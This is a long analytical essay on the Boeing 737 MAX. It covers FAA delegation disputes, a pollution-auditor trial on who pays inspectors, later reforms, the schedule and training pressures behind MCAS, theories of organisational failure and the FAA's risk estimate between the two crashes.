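The FAA's engineers did object to another part of the MAX, its rudder controls. In 1989 an engine on a DC-10 broke apart and cut the hydraulic lines that moved the plane's control surfaces, and 112 people died in the crash landing at Sioux City, Iowa. The regulations require manufacturers to minimise the danger from this kind of engine failure. In 1997 the FAA told Boeing that putting new engines on the 737 would mean reassessing whether the rudder controls had enough protection.

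The MAX had new engines, but in 2016 FAA managers offered Boeing a way to show compliance without changing the design. At least six FAA specialists refused to agree. An oversight board took up the dispute and convened a panel of engineers and managers. In January 2017 the panel concluded that the proposed method did not meet the minimum level of safety, and the board agreed. The responsible manager replied that the FAA had followed its rules and procedures, and closed the matter. The House committee counted at least 18 FAA officials, including 13 technical experts, who had recommended otherwise.

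The committee also describes two disputes over the 787. Boeing removed copper foil that protected the wings' fuel tanks from lightning, and built about 40 sets of wings without it before getting FAA approval. The FAA's oversight office rejected the change on 22 February 2019. Boeing appealed, and FAA managers reversed the decision a week later. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee that manufacturers may build whatever they like at their own financial risk but cannot deliver what they build without approval. An FAA official thought Boeing was exploiting this, because once it had built the wings it could argue that rejecting them would cost millions.

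The other dispute was about the 787's lithium batteries. Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, testified that a colleague had proposed enclosing them in a steel container in case of fire. Managers did not support the proposal and left the decision to Boeing's delegated organisation, which decided the container was unnecessary. In January 2013 two batteries failed, causing fire and smoke, and the FAA grounded the 787. It then required a steel container vented to the outside.

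The committee sees these cases as signs of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to regulate. Brookings adds that senior FAA staff may have career reasons to cooperate with Boeing. Bahrami, for example, left the FAA for a trade group that advocated for Boeing, then returned.

The battery case is the strongest because the fires supported the engineer's advice. But managers are entitled to overrule their staff. The committee also heard from whistleblowers, who had little reason to report cases where managers had backed engineers against Boeing. A lack of expertise could also lead the FAA to give way to Boeing. One employee in MITRE's survey compared arguing with the company to "a knife fight with Nerf weapons".

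None of these disputes concerned the cause of the MAX crashes. The oversight office's engineers did not know about the MCAS redesign, so managers had no need to overrule them.

### A trial of who pays the checker

The MAX case cannot show what Boeing's representatives would have done if someone else had paid them. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested that question in a trial with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, working with the state's pollution regulator for two years.

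Factories in Gujarat with high pollution potential had to hire an auditor to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. The rules included safeguards. The regulator had to recertify auditors every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing inaccurate reports could lose certification. But plants often paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost.

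All 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions took part. The researchers randomly chose half of them for a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the work.
- An independent agency repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

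The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Independent checks found that 29 percent of these auditors' reports falsely put pollution below the legal limit, often only just below it. Under the new system, auditors falsely reported compliance 23 percentage points less often, a fall of about 80 percent. Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants cut theirs the most.

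Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people.

Boeing's representatives arguably had a worse conflict of interest than these auditors, because an auditor who lost a client could look for another, while a representative had only one employer. Their work was also harder to check than a pollution reading, which a second team can repeat a few weeks later. No instrument can measure whether an MCAS failure should have been rated "major" or "catastrophic". The trial also tested all four changes together, so it cannot show that independent pay alone would have been enough. Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries.

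### The 2020 law

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020 kept delegation but returned some control over appointments to the FAA. Since January 2022, the FAA has had to approve each new representative that a manufacturer selects. Manufacturers still employ and pay these representatives, but the Act made it unlawful for company supervisors to interfere with their work for the FAA.

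The Act also directed the FAA to require manufacturers to adopt a code of ethics that makes safety the highest priority and a safety management system, which is a formal process for finding hazards and checking that the remedies work. It required the FAA to pay closer attention to human factors and an outside panel to review companies with delegated authority.

A year later, the Senate Commerce Committee published its *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report*, which contains statements from seven whistleblowers, according to AirInsight. Seven accounts are too few to show how common a problem is. The expert panel that the Act called for had much more evidence. It met from March 2023 to February 2024, conducted more than 250 interviews, and reviewed seven surveys and over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents.

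### What the expert panel found in 2024

Boeing had made changes of its own by then. In 2021 it separated the management of its representatives from the design engineers and business units, and in 2022 it gave the representatives an ombudsperson to consult. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* says the reorganisation reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation.

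Under the new reporting structure, Boeing could still retaliate against representatives through their salaries or their place in the ranking for furloughs (temporary layoffs). Some representatives said that their managers had treated them differently or changed their assignments after they raised concerns. Others had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones, and Boeing's written procedures still described the old structure. Company supervisors who influenced representatives' pay also took part in the annual audits of the work those representatives did for the FAA.

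The panel found a "disconnect" between senior management and other employees on safety culture. Boeing set up a reporting system called Speak Up in 2019, but employees doubted that it was anonymous and preferred to take concerns to their managers. The panel could not verify that managers recorded and resolved those concerns systematically. Managers could also end up investigating complaints from within their own reporting chain.

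FAA staff told the panel about cases where their managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the oversight team and Boeing's representatives, without consulting either. The panel does not say when these cases happened, so some may have been before the reforms.

The panel told the FAA to stop pressing representatives for information about matters outside their delegated work, such as suppliers and safety problems on aircraft in service. This protects representatives from conflicting demands, but it is in tension with the findings of the House committee, which blamed some of the silence about MCAS on representatives taking too narrow a view of their duties.

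The panel relied mainly on interviews, and some employees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. The panel asked Boeing for figures showing whether the company's measures to protect representatives' judgement had worked. Boeing provided none, so the panel could not determine how much difference the measures had made.

In September 2024 the FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of them for Boeing alone, and said it was tracking the completion of each, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). Completing them does not show that representatives feel free to reject Boeing's work. Repeating the 2016 survey with the same questions and publishing the response rate would be a better test.

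## How contracts, schedules and pay shaped the decisions

Boeing's representatives blamed schedules for some of the pressure on them. Those schedules resulted from a sales contest with Airbus that began before Boeing designed MCAS.

### The order that launched the MAX

Airbus launched the A320neo in December 2010, promising airlines up to 15 percent better fuel efficiency. Boeing at first saw no need to respond by putting new engines on the 737. In January 2011 James Albaugh, who ran its airliner division, told employees that it was "really hard to come up with a compelling business case" for doing so. He thought Boeing should probably produce a completely new small aircraft towards the end of the decade instead.

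That plan lasted a few months. That spring, according to a New York Times account cited by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the head of American Airlines warned Boeing's chief executive by phone that American was about to order hundreds of Airbus aircraft. American had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade. In July it ordered 260 aircraft from Airbus, half of them A320neos, and promised to buy 100 re-engined 737s if Boeing went ahead with them. Boeing announced the MAX on 30 August, with commitments from five airlines for 496 aircraft.

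Fitting the 737 with new engines was also cheaper than developing a new aircraft. In 2011, industry analyst Richard Aboulafia estimated that new engines would cost about $3 billion and a new aircraft about $10 billion.

Putting new engines on an existing plane was not unsafe in itself, and Airbus was doing the same. But much of the MAX's appeal to airlines that already flew 737s was that their pilots could switch to it with little training. Any difference that pilots had to learn about would make the plane harder to sell.

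### The Southwest contract

In December 2011 Boeing signed a contract with Southwest Airlines, the first US customer for the MAX. It made two promises about training:

- Boeing would pay Southwest $1 million for each MAX delivered if Southwest's pilots could not fly the MAX and the previous 737 interchangeably, for any reason.
- If the FAA required simulator training, or more than 10 hours of training of any kind, Boeing would reimburse Southwest's direct training costs beyond 10 hours.

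The committee calculates that a simulator requirement would have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. In October 2019 Southwest had 246 firm orders and options on another 115 aircraft, which comes to $361 million at $1 million per aircraft. The committee may have reached its figure by adding the 34 aircraft Southwest already had, which brings the total to $395 million.

The calculation assumes that Southwest would exercise all its options and that a simulator requirement would trigger the first promise. The second assumption is uncertain, because pilots might have been free to fly both types after one simulator session. But the figure leaves out the training costs in the second promise and anything Boeing might have owed other airlines.

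Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, and Michael Teal, its chief project engineer, told committee staff that they had taken no part in negotiating the contract and were largely unaware of it. If so, they did not make design decisions to save that particular sum. But Leverkuhn acknowledged that missing the training target would have meant compensating airlines "in some manner". The same target still applied to engineers who had not read the contract, because Boeing had made it a requirement of the programme.

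A gap in the certification rules seems to have let manufacturers make promises that could leave them with a large debt, depending on a regulator's future decision.

### Level B as a design goal

Teal called Level B training, which needs no simulator, "a design objective". In September 2013, Mark Forkner, the technical pilot who later had MCAS removed from the manual, listed Level B training among the programme's "Ground Rules".

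Boeing soon treated the goal as almost settled in its sales material. In March 2014, it told Ethiopian Airlines in a slide presentation that training would be "limited to Level B", with a small note that this was pending certification. In a press release that July, Boeing left out the note and said that pilots of the previous 737 "will not require a simulator course". The FAA did not decide the matter until August 2016.

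Boeing's promise of Level B training then limited what it could change. In March 2014 an employee worried that some new alerts might endanger Level B, which Boeing had already promised to "all our customers". That July Forkner, who was working on pilot checklists, wanted to "sell" a trimming technique as a "very intuitive basic pilot skill". A colleague replied that it might not be intuitive for younger pilots, or for those who relied too much on automation. "Probably true," Forkner answered, "but it's the box we're painted into with the Level B training requirements." They were discussing a system other than MCAS, but Boeing's hazard ratings for MCAS also depended on pilots trimming promptly.

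In a May 2015 memo, the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group, which managed training requirements, warned that six new systems might need more than Level B training. It thought pilots would need a full simulator to train on at least one of them. The group also wrote that Boeing had been arguing for three years that it could not meet the latest certification rules because of the effect on crew training. In August 2016, after test flights, the group approved Level B. The FAA believed Boeing had resolved its concerns, and estimated that pilots could finish the computer course in about two hours.

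MCAS was not among the six systems, so even if the group had insisted on simulator training in 2015, the sessions might not have included an MCAS failure.

In February 2015 Forkner emailed Teal and Leverkuhn under the heading "HELP NEEDED", asking them to intervene with the FAA group, though Teal later said that getting Level B "was never really a concern". Forkner had a personal stake in the result, having written in December 2014 that if Boeing lost Level B, the blame would be "thrown squarely on my shoulders". A month after the FAA's decision, Boeing gave his team an award for its part in developing the Level B course.

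Forkner kept defending Level B training after the FAA approved the aircraft. In June 2017 he complained in a message that Lion Air might need a simulator to fly the MAX, "maybe because of their own stupidity". The same month he told an airline that there was "absolutely no reason" to require one.

Leverkuhn and Teal defended the goal by arguing that a pilot might fly the older 737 in the morning and the MAX in the afternoon, and would be safer if the two handled alike. This is a good reason to make the aircraft similar, but it does not justify leaving pilots unaware of a difference that remained. Forkner's messages about money also suggest that safety was not the only reason for the goal.

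### The rejected airspeed system

Synthetic airspeed is the clearest case of the training goal counting against a safety feature. An airliner normally measures its speed with small tubes that sense air pressure. If these fail, a synthetic system can estimate the speed from the aircraft's GPS ground speed, angle of attack, pitch, heading and the last known wind. Boeing's 787 already had such a system.

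In February 2013 a Boeing employee raised the idea of adding it to the MAX. A technical pilot replied that it would greatly change the checklist for unreliable airspeed, which pilots must memorize. He wrote that making the system standard "would likely jeopardize the Program directive to maintain Level B training".

A year later an internal Boeing paper recommended adding the system to both the MAX and the previous generation at the next suitable software update. The system was one of eight proposals for reducing loss-of-control accidents, which had killed 1,573 people on and around Boeing aircraft from 2002 to 2011. The paper noted that the 737 was the only Boeing model with no way to remove false air data from a display and replace it with correct data. False data could also set off alarms that the crew could not cancel.

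Boeing did not add the system. According to an engineer's internal complaint, reported by The Seattle Times, engineers raised the idea three times and Teal finally rejected it because of cost and training. Leverkuhn said he had not heard of the proposal until the press reported it. In a later letter to a Senate committee, the engineer wrote that a manager had said in 2015, "People have to die before Boeing will change things." The letter is the only evidence for that remark, but the 2013 email supports the claim about training.

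Synthetic airspeed would not have stopped MCAS. But because it is calculated using the angle of attack, losing the synthetic airspeed reading could have given the Lion Air crew a clue that a sensor had failed. The committee says only that this was possible. The system Congress required for the MAX in 2022 works on a similar principle, but checks the angle of attack rather than the airspeed.

### Testing hours, countdown clocks and a stock award

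In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from the MAX's avionics regression testing, which checks that a change to the aircraft's electronics has not broken anything that worked before. To save more money, it examined cutting 3,000 hours of flight-test support and 8,000 hours in an engineering simulator, but the committee does not say that Boeing made those two cuts.

A repair to a separate fault later disabled the AOA Disagree alert on most aircraft. More regression testing might have caught the mistake, but there is no evidence that the missing hours of testing would have covered that alert.

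Boeing also put countdown clocks in the conference room where the MAX's senior managers held their reviews. The clocks counted down to the day the first aircraft would be powered up and to its first flight. Leverkuhn called them "an excitement generator", but also said that one of the programme's mantras was "the value of a day". Teal remembered them as a way "to keep everyone on schedule". Managers saw these target dates at every meeting, but large projects need deadlines, and no document links the clocks to a particular design decision.

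The MAX first flew on 30 January 2016, and Boeing gave Teal restricted stock options to thank him for his work. The committee's summary presents this as a reward for keeping to the schedule. Teal did not expect the award, so it could not have influenced his earlier decisions. It may have given him a larger stake in Boeing's share price by the time he approved the stronger MCAS on 30 March. However, he told the committee that he did not know then that the system relied on one sensor.

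### Warnings from the Renton factory

By 2018 the schedule pressure had moved to production. Boeing's factory in Renton, near Seattle, was raising its output from 47 aircraft a month to 52, and the company wanted 57 by 2019. The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that Boeing made $12 million to $15 million on each MAX. For 52 aircraft, that is $624 million to $780 million a month.

Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory and a retired naval officer, emailed Scott Campbell, the head of the 737 programme, on 9 June 2018. He wrote that 38 unfinished aircraft were standing outside, that the workforce was exhausted, and that employees under schedule pressure were "deliberately or unconsciously circumventing established processes". He recommended stopping the line until workers could catch up. He added that, for the first time in his life, he was hesitant about putting his family on a Boeing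 aircraft.

Campbell replied the next morning that quality came first and schedule second. The two men met five weeks later. Pierson testified that when he said the military would stop work in such conditions, Campbell answered, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Boeing kept raising production, and Pierson retired early in August.

Other evidence supports his description of the factory. The Seattle Times reported that the factory was about 26,600 jobs behind schedule on 30 August and about 31,000 behind a week later. When workers asked about a pause, managers told them it was impossible because of the effect on suppliers, airlines and Boeing's share price.

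After the Lion Air crash, Pierson wrote to Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, and spoke to one of Boeing's lawyers. On 19 February 2019, less than three weeks before the second crash, he wrote to every board member. He said the board never answered. Muilenburg later testified that Boeing had added quality checks and had found that it had already dealt with some of Pierson's concerns.

Pierson wrote his emails before either crash, so they are strong evidence of pressure in the factory. They offer little evidence about what caused the crashes, because he had no part in designing the MAX and said only that production mistakes "may have been made". Even a perfectly built MAX would have had the same MCAS. The faulty sensor on the Lion Air flights came from an outside repair shop, and only the disputed Ethiopian explanation of the sensor failure in the second crash points to the factory.

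### The merger, the buybacks and the board

Many accounts start with Boeing's 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas. Harry Stonecipher, who came from McDonnell Douglas and became Boeing's president, told the Chicago Tribune in 2004 that he had meant to change the culture so that Boeing was "run like a business rather than a great engineering firm". Several current and former employees told the committee that cost and schedule gradually displaced engineering judgement after the merger.

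That is evidence that Boeing's priorities changed, but it comes mostly from people looking back after two crashes. It also does not explain why Boeing chose one sensor for MCAS on the MAX after using at least two on its tanker, also designed after the merger. Some weaknesses, such as the FAA's reliance on Boeing to check its own work, were older than the merger.

From 2013 to 2019, Boeing spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares and $17.4 billion on dividends. The economist William Lazonick argues that this may have left too little for testing and safety analysis. The buybacks alone were more than four times Aboulafia's estimate of the cost of a new aircraft, so Boeing could probably have afforded more testing. But Boeing chose to re-engine the 737 in 2011 and cut the 2,000 hours of testing in 2012, both before these buybacks. The figures are therefore better evidence of what Boeing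 could afford than of why it made any particular decision.

Boeing shareholders sued on the company's behalf, arguing that its directors had breached their duties by doing too little to monitor, prevent and respond to safety problems. In September 2021 a Delaware court allowed the case to proceed, according to ProMarket. That ruling did not decide whether the directors were at fault.

The ruling still matters because it counters directors' incentive to stay uninformed. According to ProMarket's article, directors paid partly in shares gain when managers put profit first, and can more easily escape blame if they do not know how managers made the profit. Courts have begun asking what directors should have known as well as what they did know, which gives boards a reason to demand written safety reports. However, according to the same article, judges may be too harsh in hindsight, and boards may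 become needlessly confrontational in a crisis.

Better board reports might not have exposed MCAS. Leverkuhn and Teal said they had not specifically briefed Boeing's chief executive even on Level B, and Teal did not understand MCAS's main weakness.

### Five theories of organisational failure

Researchers disagree about how commercial pressure leads to accidents. Some see managers as "amoral calculators" who knowingly accept a danger when they expect to gain more than they lose. The sociologist Diane Vaughan rejected that explanation for the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers had seen hot gas erode the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters on earlier flights, and each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) stress that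 normalisation "does not require villains", because the people who approved the launch sincerely believed it was safe.

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, describes a "drift into failure", in which competition pushes an organisation towards the edge of safe operation in small steps, each making the next easier to justify. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems are so complex and tightly linked that accidents are a normal result of their design. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of pay for people with several tasks, which applies well to accidents although they were not writing about them.

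| Theory | What we should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Amoral calculator | Someone who knew of the danger and weighed it against money |
| Normalisation of deviance | Repeated warning signs that people sincerely came to accept because nothing had gone wrong |
| Drift into failure | A series of small changes, each reasonable given the one before |
| Normal accidents | A combination of faults that careful engineers could hardly have foreseen |
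| Multitask model | Success on goals that managers measured, and thin work on those they did not |

### How rewarding one task can weaken another

In a simplified version of Holmström and Milgrom's model, an engineer divides effort between keeping to schedule (s) and checking safety (q). The company can measure progress on the schedule and pays b for each unit of it. It cannot measure the quality of safety checks, so it pays nothing for them. The engineer still cares about safety and gets satisfaction worth m from each unit of checking.

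Effort has a cost, and work on one task makes the other harder to fit in. The engineer chooses s and q to make this total as large as possible:

b·s + m·q − ½s² − ½q² − k·s·q

Here k is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the two tasks compete for the engineer's time. The engineer adds effort to each task until one more unit would cost as much as it brings in:

b = s + k·q

m = q + k·s

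Solving these two equations gives:

s = (b − k·m) / (1 − k²)

q = (m − k·b) / (1 − k²)

The reward for schedule, b, has a minus sign in the last line. Raising it therefore lowers the effort that goes into safety, unless the tasks do not compete at all (k = 0). If m is 6 and k is 0.5, the results are:

| Reward for schedule (b) | Effort on schedule (s) | Effort on safety (q) | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
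| 6 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| 12 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The engineer cares equally about safety in all three rows. Total effort rises as the safety checks disappear, so a manager who watches only the schedule would see an engineer working harder and getting more done.

Remedies in the model include weakening the reward for the task that is easy to measure and giving the two tasks to different people. The authorized representatives were supposed to provide that separation, but they worked for Boeing, which was trying to meet the schedule.

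### How well the theories fit

The amoral calculator theory fits some decisions about equipment, such as Boeing's plan to argue that a modern alerting system would cost too much. Managers seem to have rejected synthetic airspeed for similar reasons. The theory fits MCAS much less well. No known document shows that anyone at Boeing predicted MCAS would cause a crash and went ahead anyway. The engineer who foresaw "a large mistrim" in June 2016 wrote in the same message, "I don't think this is safety."

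Normalisation of deviance best explains how Boeing handled the AOA Disagree alert. Boeing knew the aircraft did not match the approved design, decided the fault was harmless and kept delivering them. The explanation fits MCAS less well, even though the test pilot's slow reaction was copied from one document to the next without being followed up. The shuttle's engineers had seen damaged seals for years, but the MAX had carried passengers for only 17 months before the first crash, and there was no long series of MCAS failures that crews had survived. Boeing's mistake with MCAS was to trust an untested assumption about pilots.

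Barkett and colleagues list the MAX as a case of normalised deviance, citing Boeing's judgment that each change to MCAS was acceptable. They also cite FAA managers who overruled their engineers, though the disputes that the House committee describes were about systems other than MCAS. Their paper compares three disasters, chosen because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They acknowledge that such cases can show how these processes work but not how often they end in failure.

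Dekker's idea of drift, in which a system moves towards failure in small steps, describes fairly well how MCAS lost protections and gained power between the tanker and the final MAX. But the redesign of March 2016 was not a small step. Drift is also hard to disprove, because almost any project that ends in disaster looks in hindsight like a series of steps towards it.

Perrow's theory fits what happened in the cockpit, where one bad sensor caused several problems at once. But careful engineers could have foreseen the danger, and a Boeing employee had asked in 2015 about a single faulty sensor. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that people usually knew of the hazards behind such disasters and did not act on them, so the disasters are not freak accidents.

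The multitask model explains more of what happened with MCAS than the other models do. It was easy to measure whether Boeing got Level B training, met its first-flight date and delivered planes. Nobody had a comparable measure of whether a hazard rating was right, and Boeing did not redo its analysis after the redesign. A former employee told Bloomberg that the company's performance reviews had focused on cost savings, not safety. Kroll and colleagues describe a similar effect, in which organisations treat risk management as a formality while putting their effort elsewhere.

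The evidence for the model is still indirect. No one has published figures on how Boeing's engineers divided their time or how much of their pay depended on the schedule. The model also cannot explain why the people who did consider repeated MCAS activation in 2016 reached the wrong conclusion.

### Why the likely cost did not prevent the failure

By January 2020 Boeing put the cost of the crashes at $19 billion, according to a Guardian headline that the committee cites. The MAX had been out of service for ten months and would stay on the ground for ten more, so the final cost was probably higher. The Southwest contract had put at most about $395 million at risk:

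$395 million / $19 billion = about 2 percent

On those two sums alone, a company that cared only about money should have accepted the simulator requirement if it reduced the chance of such a disaster by more than about 2 percentage points. But simulator training would also have affected other customers and delayed deliveries, and it would have left the flaw in MCAS unfixed. Having MCAS use both sensors would have dealt with the danger more directly.

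Boeing seems never to have weighed the expected cost of an MCAS-related crash against the savings from Level B training. It rated MCAS hazards on the assumption that pilots would cope, which made the expected cost look close to nothing, while the savings were large and easy to explain. Commercial pressure can do harm this way without anyone deciding to trade lives for money, because it discourages people from questioning the assumption that makes the danger look negligible.

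The people who made the decisions were also unlikely to be in the same jobs when the consequences appeared. Teal left his post on the MAX in March 2017 and Leverkuhn left his in April 2018, both for other senior jobs at Boeing. Forkner joined Southwest that July, three months before the first crash.

The threat to Boeing's reputation was fairly weak. According to ProMarket, early press coverage largely followed Boeing's account and blamed foreign airlines. Investors were not alarmed either. Boeing's shares rose from $383 three weeks before the Lion Air crash to $440 nine days before the second crash.

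## Deciding whether to ground the aircraft after the first crash

The MAX kept carrying passengers for the 132 days between the Lion Air crash and the Ethiopian Airlines crash. Within ten days of the first crash, the FAA had decided that the design was unsafe and would have to change. It let the aircraft keep flying in the meantime because it expected pilots to cope with the fault once warned.

### The directive of November 2018

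Indonesian investigators shared their first analysis of the flight recorder with the FAA on 4 November 2018. According to the FAA, the analysis showed faulty angle-of-attack readings and stabiliser movements consistent with repeated MCAS commands. The FAA assessed the risk the next day and decided to act urgently. Boeing sent airlines its bulletin on false sensor readings on 6 November. A day later the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive that made a modified version of Boeing's advice compulsory.

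In the directive, the FAA warned that one false reading could lead to repeated nose-down commands and "possible impact with terrain". It listed nine signs of the fault, such as a shaking control column or conflicting airspeed readings. If the stabiliser moved by itself and any of these signs appeared, pilots had to follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser.

Neither Boeing's bulletin nor the directive named MCAS. FAA staff had named it in a draft, but the agency took the name out. Stephen Dickson, who became head of the FAA in 2019, told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that an unfamiliar name might have confused crews in an emergency. The FAA wanted crews to recognise a runaway stabiliser rather than troubleshoot MCAS.

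The FAA's emergency directive after the first crash did not name MCAS, the software that had repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. An unfamiliar name might not have helped pilots in the middle of an emergency, but they would also read the directive on the ground, where they had time to learn how the system worked. The name was unfamiliar only because Boeing had asked to leave it out of the pilots' manual and the FAA had agreed.

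The FAA concluded from the Lion Air flight of 28 October that an "average line crew with no prior awareness" could work out the fault and correct it with existing procedures. But it had data from only that flight and the one that crashed.

### What Boeing told airlines and pilots

Many airlines asked Boeing for more information, and on 10 November it sent them a description of MCAS. Boeing explained what triggered the system, how far it moved the stabiliser and that it could act repeatedly, but did not mention the crash.

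When Boeing met the American Airlines pilots' union on 27 November, a Boeing official called MCAS "just a little bit of software". A union official objected that the Lion Air pilots "didn't even know the damn system was on the airplane". Boeing said it was considering several changes, including limiting MCAS to one activation, and expected to finish in "maybe six weeks-ish". That would have been early January, but the FAA was soon planning for July 2019. The later date meant relying on a warning to pilots for eight months instead of six weeks, which is harder to justify.

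In January 2019 Boeing still saw little need for training and proposed that pilots moving to the MAX only read about the revised MCAS. It wrote that the differences MCAS made "do not affect pilot knowledge, skills, abilities, or flight safety". On 1 March the FAA agreed to evaluate the proposal but warned that reading might not be enough, because it is acceptable on its own only if a pilot can forget the material without endangering the flight. The simulator tests were scheduled for 13 March, the day the FAA grounded the aircraft.

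### How the FAA estimated the risk

The FAA uses its Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) to estimate the danger from faults in aircraft already in service. The agency uses the results to decide whether a condition is unsafe and to choose a remedy, according to the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022). In outline, an engineer multiplies how often the fault occurs by the chance that it causes a crash and by how much the fleet will fly. Multiplying the result by the number of people killed in each crash gives the expected deaths.

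The FAA made its calculation for the MAX on 3 December 2018. The House committee reports these inputs:

- a fleet of 4,800 aircraft;
- a fleet lifetime of 30 years;
- 1 crew in 100 failing to respond properly to a false MCAS activation;
- five deaths on the ground for every 100 on board.

The forecast was more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths if Boeing did not repair MCAS. The calculation assumed that pilots already had the directive, although the figures are often described as what would happen if nothing was done.

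A review board at the FAA's Seattle certification office considered the estimate on 11 December. *The Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a hearing record from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, reproduces the board's form, which compares the calculated risks with guidance values. The board treated the fault as an unsafe condition but judged the risk to the fleet low enough for flights to continue until airlines installed the repair.

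Boeing's safety review board had its own thresholds for deciding whether the company had to deal with a fault, but they did not determine whether the aircraft should stop flying. The board counted a fault as a safety issue if it could cause a catastrophe more than once in a billion flights, unless the chance of one over the fleet's remaining life was below 10 percent. If the fault could cause a catastrophe more than once in 10 million flights, it counted regardless of the risk over the fleet's remaining life. On 15 November the board, which had titled the issue "High Crew Workload", decided that a crew's wrong response to a false sensor reading could cause a crash more than once in a billion flights.

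### From 15 crashes to a chance of about 1 percent

If all 4,800 aircraft flew for 30 years, the FAA's estimate works out as follows:

4,800 × 30 = 144,000 aircraft-years

15 / 144,000 = about 1 crash in 9,600 aircraft-years

If each aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year, that is one crash in about 29 million flight hours, roughly 35 times the rate allowed for a catastrophic failure. Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, said he knew of no other approved airliner with such an estimate.

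But few of those 4,800 aircraft existed yet. Boeing delivered nearly 150 between the crashes, bringing the fleet from about 240 to 387, an average of roughly 313:

313 × 132/365 = 113 aircraft-years

113 / 9,600 = 0.012

The FAA's figures implied a 1.2 percent chance of another crash in those 132 days. If the FAA allowed for the fleet growing gradually, its figures covered fewer aircraft-years, so the implied crash rate was higher. Half as many aircraft-years would double the chance to 2.4 percent.

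The FAA could predict 15 crashes and still call the risk low enough to continue because it was counting on a small fleet and a short wait for a fix. But the wait it planned for was longer than the 132 days between the two crashes. If deliveries continued at the same pace, the chance of another crash between the board's meeting and the end of July comes to about 3 percent.

### What a second crash can show about the estimate

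The Ethiopian crash does not prove the estimate wrong, because an event with a 1 percent chance sometimes happens. The FAA often makes such estimates, and this one is famous because a crash followed. If the agency accepted a 1 percent risk 100 times, it should expect about one crash even if every estimate was right.

The crash makes higher estimates more believable. The table uses the FAA's inputs, changing only the share of crews who fail to respond properly.

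| Crews who fail | Crashes over the fleet's life | Chance of a crash in the 132 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15 | 1.2 percent |
| 1 in 10 | 150 | 11 percent |
| 1 in 2 | 750 | 45 percent |

A crash was over nine times as likely if 1 crew in 10 failed as if 1 in 100 did. Someone who had been 90 percent sure of the FAA's figure of 1 in 100, and 10 percent sure of 1 in 10, should have moved to about even odds after the first crash. One crash is much less useful for telling 1 in 10 from 1 in 2, because it was fairly likely under both.

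The FAA's figures also imply how often MCAS would act on a false reading. If 1 such activation in 100 ended in a crash, 1 crash in 9,600 aircraft-years means 1 activation in 96 aircraft-years. The fleet flew about 113 aircraft-years between the crashes, so the FAA should have expected 1.2 activations. The only known one was on the Ethiopian flight. One case is too few to confirm the rate, but it suggests that the FAA's main mistake was overestimating how often crews would recover.

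In December there was already reason to doubt that only 1 in 100 crews would fail to recover. One of the two Lion Air crews had failed. Neither crew had received the directive, so their results couldn't show how warned crews would do, but they didn't support a 99 percent success rate. The FAA also seems not to have known that a Boeing test pilot had reacted too slowly in a simulator.

### Who saw the estimate, and what reviewers found

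The House committee could not establish how far up the FAA the estimate went. The agency declined to say who had known of it or to hand over its internal messages. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, said he knew the method but not the details of this analysis. When he briefed DeFazio and a colleague on 14 February 2019, the FAA described the Lion Air crash as a "one-off".

Dickson, who was not at the FAA at the time, defended its staff at the December 2019 hearing. He said they had not known the root cause of the crash, and that early data had also pointed to problems with crew performance and maintenance. In later written answers, he acknowledged that the FAA had known a faulty sensor set off MCAS, and had settled on a design change by the time it issued the directive.

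The FAA made its estimate before it properly understood MCAS. The Transportation Department's Inspector General found in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021) that the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the system until after the first crash. According to the House committee, the FAA began its first detailed analysis of MCAS in January 2019, a month after the review board met. The FAA never finished the resulting report, and an employee opened and printed the draft the day after the Ethiopian crash.

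In 2023 the Inspector General reviewed the FAA's decisions after both crashes and found that they were in line with its risk assessment process, according to HSToday. But AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max* reports that the guidance for that process was more than a decade old, that the FAA lacked measurable data on human factors, and that its engineers needed more standardised training. The FAA agreed to all seven of the Inspector General's recommendations.

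According to these findings, the FAA carried out the assessment its process called for and broke no rule. But the result depended on an untested guess about pilots, so this was closer to meeting a rule only formally.

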